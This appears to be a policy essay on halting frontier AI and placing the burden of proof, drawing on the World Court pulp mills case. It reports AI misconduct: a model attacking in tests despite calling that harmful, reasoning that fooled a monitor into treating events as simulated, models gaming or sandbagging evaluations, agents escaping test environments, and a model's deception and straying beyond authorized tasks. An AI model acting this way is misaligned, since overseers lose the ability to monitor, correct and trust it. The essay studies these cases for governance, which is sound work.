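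Even a low estimate of the risk can justify a halt, because the possible loss is so large. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Under the Leubsdorf-Posner rule, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss would justify a halt costing up to $8 trillion, provided that the halt removed the danger rather than postponed it.

A sceptic can fairly object that this argument would let anyone stop any project by naming a catastrophe and giving it a small probability. Argentina would have won that way if the judges had accepted doubt as enough. The 2006 majority avoided this problem by requiring evidence that pointed towards irreparable harm. There is now some evidence of that kind for AI, which shows models acting recklessly in pursuit of a narrow task. Such behaviour is far from a takeover, but the evidence is stronger than any Argentina produced about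 the mills' effluent.

### Whether anyone could prove a model safe

Uruguay could have tried to prove its mills harmless, but nobody can yet calculate how a new AI model will behave. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, and the company says that building tests that predict how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in Toronto that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Questioning them does not solve this problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated repeats of the July incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said,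 when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. So neither good behaviour in a test nor the right answer to a question is strong evidence of safety.

A law that required proof of safety would therefore act as a ban for now. Supporters of the *Statement* can accept that, since they want a ban until the science improves. Anyone who wants a standard that a careful developer could meet has to ask for less, such as evidence that a particular safeguard stops a particular failure.

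Anthropic produced such evidence when it tested its monitoring systems on the recorded incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In a replica of that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. A regulator could use results like these to insist on one monitor and reject another, although they would not show that the next model was safe.

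### Whether a halt could be checked

Argentina would have known within a day if Botnia had defied an order to stop building. AI training is harder to detect because data centres look much the same whatever their computers are doing, and research on algorithms may leave no outward sign at all. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats verification as a central problem in its draft, and relies on keeping track of chips because inspectors can count them. The institute also warns that better training methods could weaken the agreement by letting people do more with the computing power its cap allows.

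Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, and he believes AI can be built safely. He has an obvious interest in development continuing, as do OpenAI's leaders. His point about rivals is still a good argument against a halt in a single country. It is much weaker against an agreement that included China, if inspectors could check compliance, and weaker still against Christiano's pause for security, which is partly meant to stop China from stealing the technology.

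### Who had to prove what in 2026

Governments and companies made several decisions in 2026 about whether to stop a model, and they put the burden of proof in different places.

The American order of June was the closest equivalent to the halt Argentina wanted. Export controls let the Commerce Department act without persuading a judge first. An executive order the same month had described early government access to top models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose how the testing framework works. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing what a developer must show to keep a model on the market, whereas the World Court published the reasons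 for its 2006 decision.

OpenAI voluntarily shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The burden of showing safety was on the developer, as advocates of safety first want, but OpenAI also set the standard and judged the results. A company can lower a standard it sets for itself, and the temptation grows when a competitor is about to release something better. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back anyway, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

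The European Union lets a developer release a model without first proving to an official that it is safe. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, because both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments.

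The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the Commission has no power over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, the same line between building and running that Uruguay drew at Fray Bentos. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches real companies counts as real-world testing, and the developers could answer that they never meant it to reach them. If the developers are right, the law does not cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.

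On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place". This is close to what Argentina wanted from the Court in 2010, with the burden of proof on the builder. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His conclusion is harsh for a proposal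 that is a day old, but it is accurate until someone adds the missing parts.

| Decision | Who had to show what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| US order, June | Not public | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The developer, that the model met its own standard | The developer |
| EU powers, from August | The Commission, that the developer broke the law | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
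| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | The developer, that its safeguards are sufficient | Nobody yet |

### A short suspension until a developer meets a duty

Vinuesa would have suspended construction only until Uruguay had met its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. An AI regulator could similarly name a duty that a developer can complete, and block the developer's next step until it has done so.

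Anthropic has tried a version of this on itself. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, mostly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". Both cases show that a developer can stop for some weeks and survive, whereas Uruguay's evidence in 2006 was that even a suspension would probably drive the mills away.

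Suspending work until a developer meets a safety duty suits security better than alignment. A regulator could hire a team to try to steal the model's weights, and lift the suspension once a serious attempt had failed. No comparable test shows that a model is well behaved, so a suspension until a developer had "solved" alignment might never end. Like Vinuesa's order, any such suspension would need a final date. Meeting the duty also might not remove the danger, because a developer could secure its weights perfectly and then train a reckless model.

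### Promises that bind

Most commitments by AI companies, like Uruguay's assurances to the Court in 2006, carry no stated penalty for breaking them. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, but nothing prevents the company from dropping it.

A legislature could make such promises enforceable, so that breaking one was an offence even if no harm followed. Provisional measures have worked that way since LaGrand. Developers would write much of the technical detail, since they know more about the field than officials do. They would also promise as little as possible, so the law would need to set a minimum. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about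 9 per cent in 14 days and by roughly 45 to 75 per cent in 60 to 90 days. Evaluators could barely finish a set of tests in 14 days, but would have time to learn something in 60 to 90.

### Experts who see the evidence

In 2010, Al-Khasawneh and Simma wanted the Court to use independent experts. AI companies have taken some steps towards doing the same. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic already works with some.

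METR's experience shows how much depends on the terms. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered. This is better than the secret advice that the two dissenting judges objected to, since readers know who the experts are and that evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions on trust.

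The confidentiality is reasonable, because publishing details that speed up other developers could make the danger worse. A regulator could read the full report in private and act on it, as courts do with trade secrets. The evaluators would also need security of tenure. METR's separate investigation of the four incidents runs for eight weeks, and any extension requires Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs, and it may well do so, but an inspector would be in a stronger position if the company could not end the inspection.

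### A burden of proof that shifts at a stated capability

Altman and Brockman's proposal could become a workable rule if somebody filled its gaps. Developers would proceed at their own risk and pay for any harm until their systems reached a stated level of capability. They would then have to show specified safeguards before going further. Most developers would never reach that level, so the rule would avoid the main fault in Vinuesa's standard, which is that almost any large project would have failed it.

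Choosing the measure is difficult. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. METR's task length is closer to what people fear, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose, or its developer might stop just below the threshold.

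The level would also need regular revision. If a legislature had chosen 100 hours in November 2026, METR's trend implies that public models would cross it about seven months later, and many laws take longer than that to pass. It would make more sense for a statute to create the rule and for a regulator to set the number.

OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An advantage of this limit is that it describes the danger directly. A developer could try to meet it by letting outsiders test its monitors on known failures, such as the 2026 incidents, and publishing how many the monitors missed. The results would be evidence only about past failures, so regulators would have to add new failures to the test as they appeared.

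Refusing to cooperate could also shift the burden of proof to the developer, as the Court suggested for states outside the climate treaties. A developer that opened its records and let evaluators in would have to show safety only once its system reached the capability level, while one that kept them out would have to show it at any level.
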